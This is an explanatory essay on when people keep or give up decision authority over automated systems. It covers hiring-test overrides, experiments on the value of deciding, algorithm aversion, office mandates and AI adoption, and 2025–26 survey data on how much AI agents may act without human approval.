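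## Managers who overrule hiring tests

Decisions to overrule a hiring test are easier to evaluate than decisions to ignore a prediction market. When managers ignored a market, there was usually no way to tell what would have happened if they had followed it. If a recruiter passes over the applicant with the best score and hires someone else, the firm learns how long the person it hired stays in the job. It sometimes learns how long the top scorer stays too, because a recruiter may hire that applicant a month later.

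*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) used records of this kind to study whether recruiters overrule a test because they know something it missed. Letting people reject automated recommendations improves a firm's decisions only if they tend to reject the recommendations that are wrong. Otherwise, they keep the right to decide, but the firm's decisions are no more accurate.

### Green, yellow and red applicants

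The 15 firms in the study hired people for simple service jobs, similar to data entry, grading standardized tests or answering calls. The firms paid for several weeks of training, but half of the workers who left did so within 99 days. The firms therefore bought a test meant to find people who would stay. Applicants filled in an online questionnaire about their skills, personality and likely behaviour at work. An algorithm then rated each applicant green (48%), yellow (32%) or red (20%), based on how earlier applicants' answers related to their later performance.

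Before the firms introduced the test, recruiters relied on interviews and résumés. Afterwards, the firms encouraged recruiters to consider the test rating but kept a human in the loop by letting them hire whomever they preferred.

The firms introduced the test at different sites at different times, so the researchers could compare sites that had it with sites that did not yet have it. People hired with the test stayed about 25% longer and were 7.5 percentage points more likely to stay a year. The firms benefited even though recruiters kept all their authority. Firms that expect a test to help are the most likely to buy one, so other firms might gain less.

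Hoffman and colleagues then counted exceptions. An exception occurs when a recruiter hires a yellow applicant while a green one is not hired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one is not hired. Suppose six green and four yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the recruiter hires one of each. The recruiter has passed over five green applicants for the yellow one, which counts as five exceptions. Hiring two yellow applicants would have produced twelve exceptions, the maximum, so the recruiter's exception rate is 5 ÷ 12, or 42%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

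### Did the recruiters know better?

A recruiter might make exceptions for good or bad reasons, and the study's model allows for both. It treats the recruiter as choosing applicants by a weighted sum:

*(1 − k) × value to the firm + k × recruiter's private reason*

The private reason could be a shared hobby, a prejudice or a mistaken belief about what makes a good worker. A recruiter with *k* = 0 cares only about the firm, so they overrule the test only when an interview has revealed something useful. Among such recruiters, those who make more exceptions should make better hires. If recruiters who make more exceptions make worse hires, some of them must be biased or mistaken.

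Hoffman and colleagues found the second pattern among the 445 recruiters by comparing those at the same site who had similar mixtures of applicants. When a recruiter's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, or roughly 10 percentage points, the people they hired stayed about 6% less time. Exceptions also removed much of the benefit of testing. The test lengthened stays by about 26% at a site with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at a site one standard deviation above average.

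To check whether the green applicants whom recruiters turned down were unusually weak, the researchers looked at applicants who were passed over one month and hired later. Green applicants passed over for a yellow one stayed 4% longer in the job than the yellow applicant did, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was clearer when the recruiter had chosen a red applicant. Green applicants who were passed over stayed about 14% longer than the red one, and yellow applicants 12% longer. These comparisons may be a little unfair to the recruiters, because the rejected applicants who were later hired were perhaps better than those who never were. Even so, a firm with these results would have more reason to restrict the hiring of red applicants than to stop recruiters choosing between yellow and green.

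Recruiters might also have accepted shorter stays in return for faster workers. Six of the firms recorded output per hour, for about a quarter of all the workers hired. In these records, recruiters who made more exceptions did not appear to hire more productive people.

The largest gap in the data is that it includes hires but not job offers. If every green applicant declines and the recruiter then hires a yellow one, the record shows an exception even though the recruiter followed the test. The results held in groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely to happen. But some recruiters may be worse at persuading good applicants to accept, which would make them appear to overrule the test. Comparing recruiters at the same site would not remove this problem.

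Human judgment also had little to add in these jobs. Each employee worked alone on essentially one task, and the recruiters rarely supervised the people they hired, so they had few chances to learn from their mistakes. By contrast, Hoffman and colleagues cite research on scientific grants in which expert reviewers added information that applicants' CVs and other figures lacked.

None of this shows why recruiters wanted to overrule the test or why the firms let them. Prejudice, overconfidence and pleasure in making the decision could all produce the same records. A firm that sees a recruiter hire a red applicant cannot tell whether the interview went very well or the recruiter is biased, so it may leave the decision to the recruiter. It may also worry that taking the decision away would demoralize its recruiters, a risk the researchers mention.

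### Paying to keep a decision

In a laboratory, researchers can control what people know and earn, which makes it easier to see whether people want the right to decide for its own sake. Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, had students in Zurich play a card game in pairs. The principal started with the right to pick a card that determined both players' pay, while the agent could only recommend one.

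The game used 36 cards. One lay face up and paid each player 10 points. Among the 35 face-down cards, one paid the principal 40 points, another paid the agent 40, and 33 paid nothing. The principal first decided whether to give the agent the right to pick a card. Each player then chose how much effort to spend on a chance of seeing all the cards, and a better chance required more effort.

Whether the principal should give up the choice depended on how much the principal earned from the agent's favourite card. If the principal earned 35 points from it, the principal lost little when the agent picked it, and an agent who had the final say would search harder. The researchers calculated that principals who cared only about their earnings should always give up the choice in this case, and should always keep it if they earned only 20 points from the card. The experiment included two versions of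 each case, which differed in how much the agent earned from the principal's favourite card.

| Principal's points from agent's favourite card | Agent's points from principal's favourite card | Best choice for principal | Share who gave up the choice | Average points if kept | Average points if given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | Keep | 16.3% | 18.3 | 17.6 |
| 20 | 20 | Keep | 13.9% | 19.0 | 15.0 |
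| 35 | 35 | Give up | 35.5% | 19.1 | 24.9 |
| 35 | 20 | Give up | 42.7% | 18.4 | 26.6 |

In the last version, principals who kept the choice earned 8.2 points less per round than those who gave it up, and their agents earned less too. Misjudging the agents doesn't fully explain this, because in 92% of the cases where principals kept the choice, their own stated expectations of how hard the agent would search implied that they would have earned more by giving it up. Practice helped only somewhat. In a longer experiment of 50 rounds, with an even stronger incentive to give up the choice, principals still kept it more than 40% of the time in the second half.

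Part of the explanation seems to be that people dislike being overruled. Some principals gave up the choice, found their own best card and then watched the agent pick a different one. They were less likely to give up the choice in the next round than principals who had seen nothing, although the agent's card paid both groups the same. Principals were also more willing to give up the choice in a version where they could never see the cards afterwards, even though doing so paid less. Fehr and colleagues suggest that they wanted to avoid regret. A manager who hands decisions to an AI agent and then reads its log might feel a similar regret on finding a case they would have handled better.

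People who lacked the final say often stopped trying. Depending on the version, between 30% and 50% of them made no effort to see the cards, even though a 10% chance of seeing them cost only a quarter of a point. Suppose a principal has given up the choice and the agent has a 55% chance of seeing the cards. In the other 45% of cases the agent will normally follow the principal's recommendation, and a good one raises the principal's pay from 10 points to 40. A 10% chance of being able to make that recommendation is therefore worth:

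*0.45 × 0.10 × 30 = 1.35 points*

That is more than five times what it costs. The result is worrying for a firm that relies on a human on the loop, because many people in a comparable position in the game did not look.

### What the right to decide is worth

A principal in the card game might have kept the choice because they disliked risk or did not trust their own guess about the agent. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, designed an experiment to rule out these explanations and measure any remaining preference for keeping the choice.

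It also had principals and agents. Whoever held the decision right chose between two versions of a project and decided how much effort to put into making it succeed. The researchers asked principals for the minimum effort they would require from the agent, rather than whether they wanted to delegate. If the agent had privately chosen at least that much, they got the decision. Otherwise, the principal kept it. A principal who answers carefully will name the effort at which they do not mind who decides.

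Keeping the decision and delegating it are then two gambles, each with a given chance of a given payment. Later in the session, the researchers showed principals the same gambles without mentioning who had made the choices behind them, and measured how large a guaranteed payment principals valued as much as each gamble.

For example, suppose a principal would require an effort of 60 from the agent. Later, the same person values the gamble that came from their own choices at 100 points and the gamble that came from an agent making an effort of 60 at 117. As plain gambles, the second is clearly better. But the principal had been indifferent between them when the first included the right to decide, so:

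*100 + value of deciding = 117*

A person who would give up 17 points to make a choice values the right to decide at 17 points. In the experiment, principals valued the delegated gambles 16.7% more on average than the ones they controlled. Most people placed a positive value on deciding, and those who valued it highly in one round tended to do so in others. The value also rose with the amount at stake, so it was not a small fixed sum that would be trivial in a large business decision.

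These figures make it more believable that a manager's authority over each payment could be worth $5, as it was to an imaginary firm, though they don't show what the real sum would be. They also suggest that people will give up control if the gain is large enough. Someone with a premium of 17% would refuse to hand over a decision for a gain of 10% but should accept a gain of 50%. A salaried manager may refuse much larger gains, however, because the shareholders would bear the loss.

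Bartling and colleagues mention one case in which executives may have done this. In 1998 the drug companies Glaxo Wellcome and SmithKline Beecham called off what would have been the largest merger yet because their top executives could not agree on who would decide what. The companies merged two years later, after SmithKline Beecham's chief executive retired. As the researchers acknowledge, this is only an anecdote, and executives who fight over decision rights may also be fighting over jobs and pay.

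People can also value making a decision without wanting power over others. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) reports experiments in France and Japan that separated three possible motives: a desire for power, for independence from others and for self-reliance. People in both countries valued control, but only the desire for self-reliance had a significant effect. If this is also true of managers, those who keep the final say may care little about rank and prefer to rely on their own judgment. They may then be as reluctant to depend on software as on a colleague, even though using software gives them no power over another person.

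### An adjustment of two points

People may need very little control to accept an automated decision. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to predict how real high-school students had ranked on a mathematics test, on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants could earn a bonus for accuracy. They could rely on a statistical model, but the researchers told them it was wrong by 17.5 points on average.

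When participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, only 32% chose the model. When they could change each forecast by up to 10 points, 76% chose it. In a second experiment, with 816 people online, the researchers varied the size of the permitted change. The model was chosen by 47% of those who could change nothing, 68% of those who could change a forecast by up to 2 points, 71% of those with a 5-point limit, and 71% of those with a 10-point limit.

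A 2-point change can at best reduce a forecast's error from 17.5 points to 15.5. People therefore seem to have wanted some say in the result more than the power to correct it. Those who could make changes usually used only about half or two-thirds of what the rules allowed. They also made better predictions than the group that could change nothing, because more of them used the model.

This gives firms a reason, largely unrelated to safety or a manager's wish for authority, to keep a human step. A firm might let its staff edit an AI system's output slightly so that they stop resisting the system, giving them a small amount of control in order to hand most of the decision to the software. But outsiders who hear that employees can change the system's decisions may assume that they correct its serious errors. With a 2-point limit on edits, they couldn't.

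People do not always need this encouragement. Logg, Minson and Moore argue in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019) that people tend to prefer algorithmic to human judgment, and point to the wide use of automated search, spelling and film recommendations. In earlier experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues had found that most people chose an algorithm if they had not yet seen it make mistakes. Managers might therefore accept an AI agent readily at first and ask for more control after its first bad error. That would be sensible if the error showed that the agent was less reliable than they had thought. But in the earlier experiments, people abandoned the algorithm even after seeing it do better than a human forecaster.

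### Authority that keeps people paying attention

A firm may also have good reason to let people decide even if nobody there enjoys having authority. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans model a company owner who must give a decision either to an employee or to an AI system. The AI's choices are closer to what the owner wants, but the employee can discover useful facts through effort and has less reason to make that effort if the AI will decide. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020), where Athey teaches, compares this loss of effort to falling asleep at the wheel.

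Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system picks the better of two applicants 80% of the time. A recruiter who interviews both has a 50% chance of finding out for certain who is better, and otherwise follows the AI. If the recruiter has the final say and does the interviews, the firm hires the better applicant in:

*0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90% of cases*

If the AI has the final say, the interviews can't change the decision, so the recruiter skips them and the firm makes the correct choice 80% of the time. Giving the recruiter the final say may not change this. Suppose a correct choice is worth $100 to the recruiter in bonuses and reputation, and the recruiter would want at least $12 for the effort of interviewing. The interviews raise the chance of a correct choice by only 10 percentage points, which is worth $10 to the recruiter, so the recruiter skips them and accepts the AI's pick, which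 is still correct 80% of the time.

If the firm uses a worse AI that is right 70% of the time, interviews raise the chance of a correct choice to 85%. That gain is worth $15 to the recruiter, who now does the interviews, so the firm makes better decisions with the worse AI. This is why, in the model of Athey and colleagues, an owner who wants the employee's effort is more likely to let the employee decide and to invest less in making the AI reliable.

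Even in this example, the firm should not always weaken the AI. Doing so gets it at most 88% correct choices, using a system that is right 76% of the time and makes the interviews just worth doing. Once the firm can buy an AI that is right more than 88% of the time, it should let the AI decide, unless it can find another way to persuade the recruiter to do the interviews. It could, for example, make a correct choice worth $130 to the recruiter. The interviews would then be worth $13 even with the 80% system, and the firm would get the full 90%. Stanford Graduate School of Business quotes Athey as saying that organizations "need to change the way they motivate people" when AI does part of their jobs.

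The model is theoretical, but the card game supports its main assumption, since people searched harder when they had the final say. A firm that keeps people in charge for this reason should care whether they make the effort, because approvals given without scrutiny would defeat its purpose.

Firms can limit discretion without eliminating it. Hoffman and colleagues cite theoretical work by Frankel showing that a firm can sometimes do best by capping the number of exceptions a recruiter may make. Recruiters would still have a reason to interview carefully, but they would have to save exceptions for the applicants they felt surest about.

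## Whether firms that call staff back to the office adopt AI more slowly

The most direct evidence suggests that firms with return-to-office mandates do not adopt AI more slowly than others. Schubert (2025), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, found that American firms that had hired more remote staff went on to hire more people with AI skills, and that this response was about twice as strong at firms with a mandate. One reason to expect slower adoption is that a firm that wants to see its staff working might also be reluctant to rely on software whose work it can't observe.

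### Job postings as a record of AI adoption

Gregor Schubert, of the University of California, Los Angeles, studied nearly all online job postings in the United States between January 2010 and September 2024. The postings do not show which firms used AI, so Schubert counted those that mentioned generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that produces text, pictures or computer code. In the year to September 2024, 6.1% of postings for technical writers mentioned it. For remote technical writing jobs the figure was 16%, according to a revised version of the study, *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026).

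This gap alone does not show that remote work led firms to adopt AI. Some tasks, such as writing, can be done well both from home and with a chatbot, and a firm that likes new technology may adopt both remote work and AI. Schubert therefore looked for firms that had gone remote because of local competition for staff, a reason unrelated to AI.

Schubert measured how much pressure a firm was under to offer home working after 2020 by multiplying two figures from 2019: the share of jobs in the firm's local labour markets that people could do at home, and the share of the firm's own jobs that they could. For example, an insurer whose clerks can work at home is under more pressure in a city full of office employers than in a city of factories and hospitals, because its clerks can more easily find home working elsewhere. A second measure replaced the first figure with the length of the average commute,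 since people with long journeys have more to gain from staying at home.

The method works only if these pressures affected AI hiring only through remote work. That could be false if, for example, cities with many office employers also have more AI specialists. But the results were similar without San Francisco, San Jose and Seattle, and before the pandemic, firms under more pressure had not been increasing their hiring for older AI skills any faster than other firms. Leaving out technology firms halved the estimated difference between firms.

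The two versions of the study differ in their methods, and the later one gives smaller estimates:

| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the AI share of postings when a firm's remote share is 10 points higher | At least 0.6 points | 0.4 points |
| The same, comparing occupations within a firm | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| Strength of the response at firms with mandates | About twice as strong | 2.5 times as strong |
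| Fall in remote hiring at the firms most exposed to AI | 19% | No estimate |

The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, because even 0.4 points is suspiciously large. The average firm in the 2026 data mentioned generative AI in only 0.09% of its postings, and 6% of its earlier postings were remote. If every 10 percentage points of remote postings added 0.4 points to the AI share, that 6% would account for 0.24 points, more than twice the actual share. The estimate therefore can't describe the average firm, though it may hold for firms that competition pushed into remote work.

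The 19% figure comes from a different comparison. Schubert compared the tenth of firms whose jobs generative AI could most easily do with a weighted mix of other firms whose remote hiring had previously followed the same path. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the remote share of postings at the most exposed firms fell by 3.4 points from 18.2%, and their total hiring fell too. The gap opened in the same quarter that ChatGPT came out, which is too soon for firms to have reorganized many jobs around it, so AI replacing remote workers may not explain the drop. Schubert also acknowledges that technology firms' large layoffs in early 2023 probably had little to do with ChatGPT.

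### Poor remote management or dislike of unseen staff

Schubert treats a return-to-office mandate as a sign that remote work has gone badly. Employees like working at home, so a firm would presumably not call them back unless it thought remote work was doing real harm. A firm that manages remote staff badly gets less from them, so it loses less by giving their tasks to AI.

The 2026 version expresses this in a simple model. Remote work makes a firm more likely to adopt AI if:

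*saving on set-up + g × loss from weaker guidance > g × gain from working at home*

Here *g* is the share of a job's tasks that AI would take over. A firm that has gone remote saves on set-up because it already has some of the data systems and technical staff that AI needs. The other two terms concern the people whose tasks the firm would automate. They may get more done at home, which is a reason to keep them, but they may also make worse decisions because their managers guide them less well.

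A control explanation would fit the same data. Ignore the saving on set-up, and suppose that AI would take over 20% of a job. At one firm, working at home adds 5% to output on those tasks but weaker guidance costs 8%. Having gone remote makes AI more attractive to this firm by:

*0.2 × (8 − 5) = 0.6% of output*

At a second firm, the loss from weaker guidance is only 5%, so going remote has made no difference to the business case for AI. But its managers would give up 3% of output on those tasks to stop depending on people they cannot watch. This makes AI more attractive to them by 0.2 × (5 + 3 − 5), or 0.6% again. Both firms might order staff back to the office and hurry to automate, much as General Electric bought more numerically controlled equipment for Lynn after it stopped letting operators there run their own department. To tell the firms apart, a researcher would have to know how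 well their staff had really worked at home.

Some details count against both explanations. If firms with return-to-office mandates wanted AI mainly to replace remote workers, whether because those workers did badly or because nobody could see them, one might expect their postings for remote jobs to mention AI skills especially often. But the link between remote work and AI within a firm was no stronger at firms with mandates than at others. Schubert concludes that the firms with mandates invested in AI across the whole company. Job postings are an imperfect test, because a firm that had completely replaced a remote job would no longer advertise it.

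Schubert's account also lost some support between the two versions. In the 2025 version, remote work had less effect on AI adoption at firms that hired for more leadership and communication skills, as one would expect if well-managed remote staff were worth keeping. But that version classified firms by their hiring in 2022, after remote work had already changed whom they hired. The revised *Organizational Technology Ladders* uses hiring in 2019 and finds that the effect was greater at firms with more managerial capacity. Good managers may both improve remote work and make AI easier to introduce, and the second effect may be larger.

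### What the mandate result can support

Fewer than 1% of the 87,032 firms in the 2026 version count as having an office mandate. Schubert took the firms' policies from a public website in March 2025, after the period of AI hiring that the study measures. A firm counts as having a mandate if it required at least one day a week in the office, and firms missing from the website count as having none.

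Schubert also matched the policies to a database made up largely of listed companies, so the firms with mandates are mostly large, while the comparison group includes tens of thousands of small firms. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), which follows business accounts for ChatGPT up to March 2026, reports that among listed American companies, larger and more research-intensive ones were the most likely to adopt ChatGPT. Schubert allows for a general difference in AI hiring between firms with and without mandates, but size could also affect how strongly a firm responds to remote work.

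The finding is about how much AI hiring rises with a firm's remote share, and it does not show which group hired more for AI overall. In the 2026 version, a remote share 10 points higher was associated with 1.0 point more AI hiring at firms with return-to-office mandates and 0.4 points more at other firms. A firm with a mandate could still have hired less for AI than other firms if it had hired almost nobody remotely. Schubert calls the comparison suggestive and does not claim that mandates cause AI adoption.

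Another possible explanation is the power of chief executives. Ding and Ma found that powerful chief executives were more likely to issue mandates, and an executive who can order staff back to the office can presumably also order an AI programme. This would explain a high level of AI hiring at mandate firms better than a steep response to remote work, but the two are hard to separate when so few firms have mandates.

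With these reservations, the study is evidence against the prediction that firms keen to supervise people will be slow to adopt AI. It does not test whether those firms will supervise the AI closely. For example, a job posting for a marketing manager who can use ChatGPT does not show whether software may send a customer an offer without that manager's approval. The data also end in September 2024, before capable AI agents were common.

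### Trust and clear instructions

Later surveys measure AI use directly. Makridis (2026), in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, used a Gallup panel of more than 30,000 American employees. The share who used AI at least several times a week rose from under 10% in 2023 to over 27% in early 2026. People who thought their employer had a clear AI strategy were about 27 percentage points more likely to use AI that often, after allowing for differences such as age and education. Trust in the firm's leaders had a much weaker independent association with frequent use.

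The survey is at most weak evidence that controlling firms adopt AI more slowly, and only if control breeds distrust. It asked whether employees trusted their leaders, whereas a control motive depends on how far leaders trust employees. A domineering chief executive can also have a very clear strategy. And people who use AI every day have more reason to know their employer's strategy, so they may have started using it before they knew the strategy.

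Trust seems to matter more for what people do with AI. Frequent users who trusted their leaders reported larger productivity gains, and they tended to use AI more for learning and finding ideas and less for automating routine work. If staff distrust managers who distrust them, a controlling firm might use as much AI as a trusting one but direct more of it at replacing routine labour. Makridis did not test this.

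Comparisons between countries do not settle the question either. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a review of how researchers measure AI use, lists a study that attributes part of the gap in adoption between the United States and Europe to management practices. But better management is not necessarily looser, and a firm that sets targets and checks results may find AI easier to introduce than one that leaves its staff alone.

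### A teleworker and an AI agent compared

Working from home and using an AI agent both put work out of a manager's sight, so a manager who dislikes remote work might also dislike AI agents. Economists have also noticed that the same jobs are often suited to both. Nick Bloom, who co-wrote the Trip.com studies, advised workers to find a role that involves meeting people in person, even if only every other month, because AI cannot do that part (quoted in Schubert).

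For a manager, though, a teleworker and an agent differ in most of the ways that matter to control:

| | Teleworker | AI agent | Who is easier to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Out of sight at home, but can come in or join a call | Has no working day to watch | Teleworker |
| Logs | Partial, and staff may resent them | Can cover every step | Agent, if somebody reads them |
| Bargaining power | Can resign, or join a union | None, but its supplier has some | Usually the agent |
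| Obedience | Can refuse or do the minimum | Normally follows instructions, but may get them wrong | Depends on the task |
| Speed | Mistakes build up over days | Mistakes build up in minutes | Teleworker |
| Whose job is at stake | Mainly the teleworker's own | The staff's, and perhaps the manager's | Depends on the manager's rank |

A firm can record everything an agent does without making it less motivated, which was a real risk with the freelancers in Kala and Lyons's trial. But if an agent takes 2,000 steps overnight, a manager who spends five seconds on each will need almost three hours to read them. Most managers will look at a summary or a sample instead, and will then know the agent's work about as well as they know a teleworker's.

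An AI agent cannot threaten to leave, as many employees did after mandates to return to the office, but the company that supplies it can raise the price or withdraw the product. In the revised *Organizational Technology Ladders*, about a third of the investor calls that discussed spending on generative AI mentioned outside vendors. A firm that replaces employees with agents from one supplier may find that the supplier has more bargaining power than any one employee did. The firm can limit this problem by keeping its data and instructions in a form that works with a rival product.

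Obedience is also less of an advantage than it sounds. The lathe operators at Lynn sometimes let a machine crash, but they also caught mistakes in the programs. An employee given a foolish instruction may call to ask whether the manager meant it. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) start their model of AI in organizations from the observation that generative AI tends to give confident wrong answers and therefore needs continuous human oversight. A manager can't correct this with a warning or the promise of promotion, and has to change the agent's instructions, restrict what it may do, or replace it.

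Speed is the strongest reason to supervise an agent more closely than a person. Suppose an employee misunderstands a discount and applies it to 40 orders a day. A manager who checks every evening will find the error after the first 40. An agent that handles one order every ten seconds would make the same mistake 2,880 times in an eight-hour day. A firm that doesn't value control for its own sake might therefore trust its staff to work from home and still require approval for an agent's orders.

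Managers who object to telework because workers might be idle have little reason to object to AI agents on that ground. Those who judge people by their presence have more reason to object, since an agent is never physically present. Managers who enjoy being in charge of people may dislike both telework and agents, because an agent gives them no one to lead.

### Owners, executives and middle managers

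An AI system can increase one person's control and reduce another's within the same firm. Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent to decide refunds that a department head and twenty staff used to handle. The chief executive can now see every refund without waiting for the head's monthly report. The head has lost most of the staff and can no longer choose what the chief executive hears about refunds. If the firm uses the same agent but requires the head to approve each refund, the head has more say over individual refunds than before, when the staff settled most of them alone.

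Owners, who are one level above executives, want the profit, and a complete record of refunds could also help the board check on the chief executive. An executive might therefore welcome a record of what staff do but still want to keep it from the board, like the bank chief who refused to let anyone else report the bank's risks. With such records, each level can see more of what the level below it does, but is also easier for the level above to inspect.

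The economist Raffaella Sadun, in slides published by the World Bank, adds that who benefits from AI depends on how good it is. AI that is only as good as ordinary workers can replace some of them and benefit experts, who become managers of AI agents. AI that is as good as experts can replace the weaker experts and may help workers, who get a better boss. Sadun gives the example of Klarna, a Swedish payments company whose AI customer-service assistant did the work of about 700 people. Klarna's headcount fell from 5,500 to 3,400 in three years, partly because of AI and partly because the company did not replace people who left. A department head there could reasonably have wondered how many managers the remaining staff would need.

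The average American manager supervises 12 people, according to MIT FutureTech's *The megamanager era* (2026), which describes AI as both a cause of such large teams and a justification for them. A manager who did nothing else in a 40-hour week would have three hours and twenty minutes for each person. Managers with teams this large may resist AI agents because they have no time to check them, and outsiders could easily mistake that resistance for an attempt to protect rank.

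Middle managers resist AI often enough that consultants complain about it. Kemp, in *Manager Support Drives Employee AI Adoption*, an article for Gallup, names middle managers and frontline staff among the sources of delay. Gallup also surveyed 23,717 American employees in February 2026 and found that they were more likely to use AI where their managers supported it. Middle managers can slow down a technology without openly refusing it, because executives depend on them to report how well it works. Ordinary workers can do this too. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, cite research on Pakistani football factories in which workers misled the owners about a technique that would have cut costs.

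Merritt and colleagues tested what makes managers reluctant to adopt AI. They showed about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain, from first-line supervisors to senior leaders, one of three videos of about two minutes. One summarized evidence that AI displaces workers, another described its benefits for productivity, and the third gave neutral facts about AI companies. The displacement video made managers much less willing to adopt AI or argue for it. About two-thirds of those who saw it scored below the neutral group's average. The productivity video had no clear average effect, perhaps because most managers already thought well of AI.

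The video about displacement also made these managers plan to hire fewer people, though they should have planned to keep or hire more if they wanted to protect the size of their departments. Their response looks more like general caution, and they also expected smaller benefits and greater risks from AI. The experiment measured intentions straight after the video, so it can't show what the managers later did at work.

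Managers with more authority over decisions were initially more enthusiastic about AI. They may have expected to control it, but they may also have had more training or experience with it. The Gallup panel shows a similar pattern in use. By early 2026, just over 40% of senior leaders used AI frequently, about twice the share among staff who managed nobody. Among firms that pay for ChatGPT, however, *How Organizations Use AI* found especially heavy use by people early in their careers. Using a chatbot is also different from letting an agent take over part of one's department.

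These differences in rank may help explain the result for mandates. Chief executives usually issue them, and Ding and colleagues found that middle managers were among those most likely to leave afterwards. A mandate is therefore better evidence of what the chief executive wants than of what department heads want. If AI gives chief executives a clearer view of the work and fewer people to persuade, those who value control have reason to buy it quickly. Department heads may then ask for the right to approve what the AI does, and a chief executive who needs their cooperation may agree.

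## How much AI agents may do without approval in 2025 and 2026

By 2026 many firms let AI agents do some low-risk work alone, but most still kept a person involved in decisions that could do serious harm. Estimates of how many firms gave agents more autonomy than this vary widely. Records of agent use are the best place to start because they do not depend on what executives know or want others to believe.

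### How programmers supervise a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) includes data from Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software. By default, users have to approve each action Claude Code takes, but they can switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had reached 750 sessions.

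Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. New users therefore tended to keep a human in the loop, while experienced users moved towards a human on the loop.

People would behave this way if they approved actions mainly because they did not yet know how reliable the agent was. But Anthropic notes that some may have just taken a while to change the default setting. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start. The person approving the actions is usually the programmer who asked for the work, and gains no authority over anyone by approving them. A department head, whose rank could be at stake, might not relax supervision in the same way.

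The other record is a random sample of 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. Anthropic used Claude to classify them. About 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or required approval. 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

The 73% is a much looser measure than a count of approvals. Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the figure as an upper limit. But some customers may have staff who check the work later, which Anthropic cannot see.

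Anthropic concludes that AI models could handle more independence than people give them, and advises governments against requiring approval for every action. The advice may be sound, but Anthropic sells AI agents and could benefit if governments follow it.

### Ten steps at a time

Most agents in ordinary businesses have less freedom than an experienced programmer gives Claude Code. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that had built agents and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had a system in use or on trial. Sixty of those 86 reported how many steps their agent took before a person intervened. For 68% it was at most ten, and for 47% it was fewer than five.

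Sixteen of the 20 teams also fixed the order of the work in advance. One agent, which helps doctors get an insurer's approval for treatment, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews the medical need, then identifies risks. It works out how to do each task but cannot change their order. A fixed order gives a firm some of the control that General Electric's managers wanted from numerically controlled machines.

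An agent that answers a question in four steps and then waits for the next question has stopped for a person but not for approval, so a limit on steps is not always an approval requirement. The respondents came largely from the researchers' own networks, and the study ended in November 2025, so the 68% describes a group of early systems and is a poor estimate for firms in general.

### What executives and developers report

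Surveys cover more firms, but their results are hard to reconcile. VentureBeat, a technology news site, asks its readers whether their firms let agents change live software based on automated tests alone. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 56% of respondents at firms with autonomous agents said their firm allowed this for some changes or was preparing to within a year, down from 75% in July. The share who expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

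Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports a late-April survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, 63% of whom rarely or never let agents run entirely by themselves. According to the chart text reposted by the website traeai, "never" meant that the person reviewed all output before the agent changed anything or opened any file.

The accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,754 senior leaders in business and government. Of these leaders, 41% said their organization let agents make or approve material business decisions (EconoTimes, *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings*, 2026). Agents could start financial transactions at 21% of the organizations and sign contracts at 19%.

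The research company Vanson Bourne surveyed 3,600 decision-makers at companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Depending on the kind of AI, 54% to 59% said their team's systems could either act within set rules without routine review or finish whole processes without human approval (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). By contrast, HFS Research and the outsourcing firm Genpact surveyed 545 executives and found that nearly 80% kept agents in assisted or supervised modes, with people approving key decisions.

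| Who answered | What the question covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 140 VentureBeat readers and panel members | Some changes to live software without human review, now or within a year | 56% yes, among firms with agents |
| 1,100 developers and other professionals | Letting agents finish tasks without stepping in | 63% rarely or never |
| 1,754 business and government leaders | Agents making or approving material decisions | 41% yes |
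| 3,600 decision-makers at large companies | AI acting within rules without routine review, or with no approval | 54 to 59% yes |
| 545 senior executives | Agents in assisted or supervised modes | Nearly 80% yes |

### Why the figures disagree

Much of the disagreement between the surveys comes from their asking different questions. Suppose 63 of a company's 100 developers check nearly everything their agents do, but the company also has one agent that corrects spelling on its help pages and publishes the corrections if they pass a test. An executive could truthfully tell VentureBeat that the company allows unreviewed changes, while most of its developers would tell Stack Overflow that they rarely or never let an agent work alone.

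VentureBeat's 56% also includes firms that were only preparing to let agents make unreviewed changes. Only 32% of the firms with agents already allowed this, and only for specific low-risk agents or changes, while another 24% were still preparing to. Vanson Bourne's figures include older technology, such as robotic process automation, which repeats a fixed set of clicks and entries. A firm can let such software run unattended for years without trusting an AI agent to choose its own steps.

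Survey results also depend on who answers. Developers know what they checked themselves, but managers answering for a whole team report what they believe happens, and they may have written a policy that nobody follows. In the Vanson Bourne survey, 45% of respondents believed their people used AI output without checking whether it was accurate or suitable.

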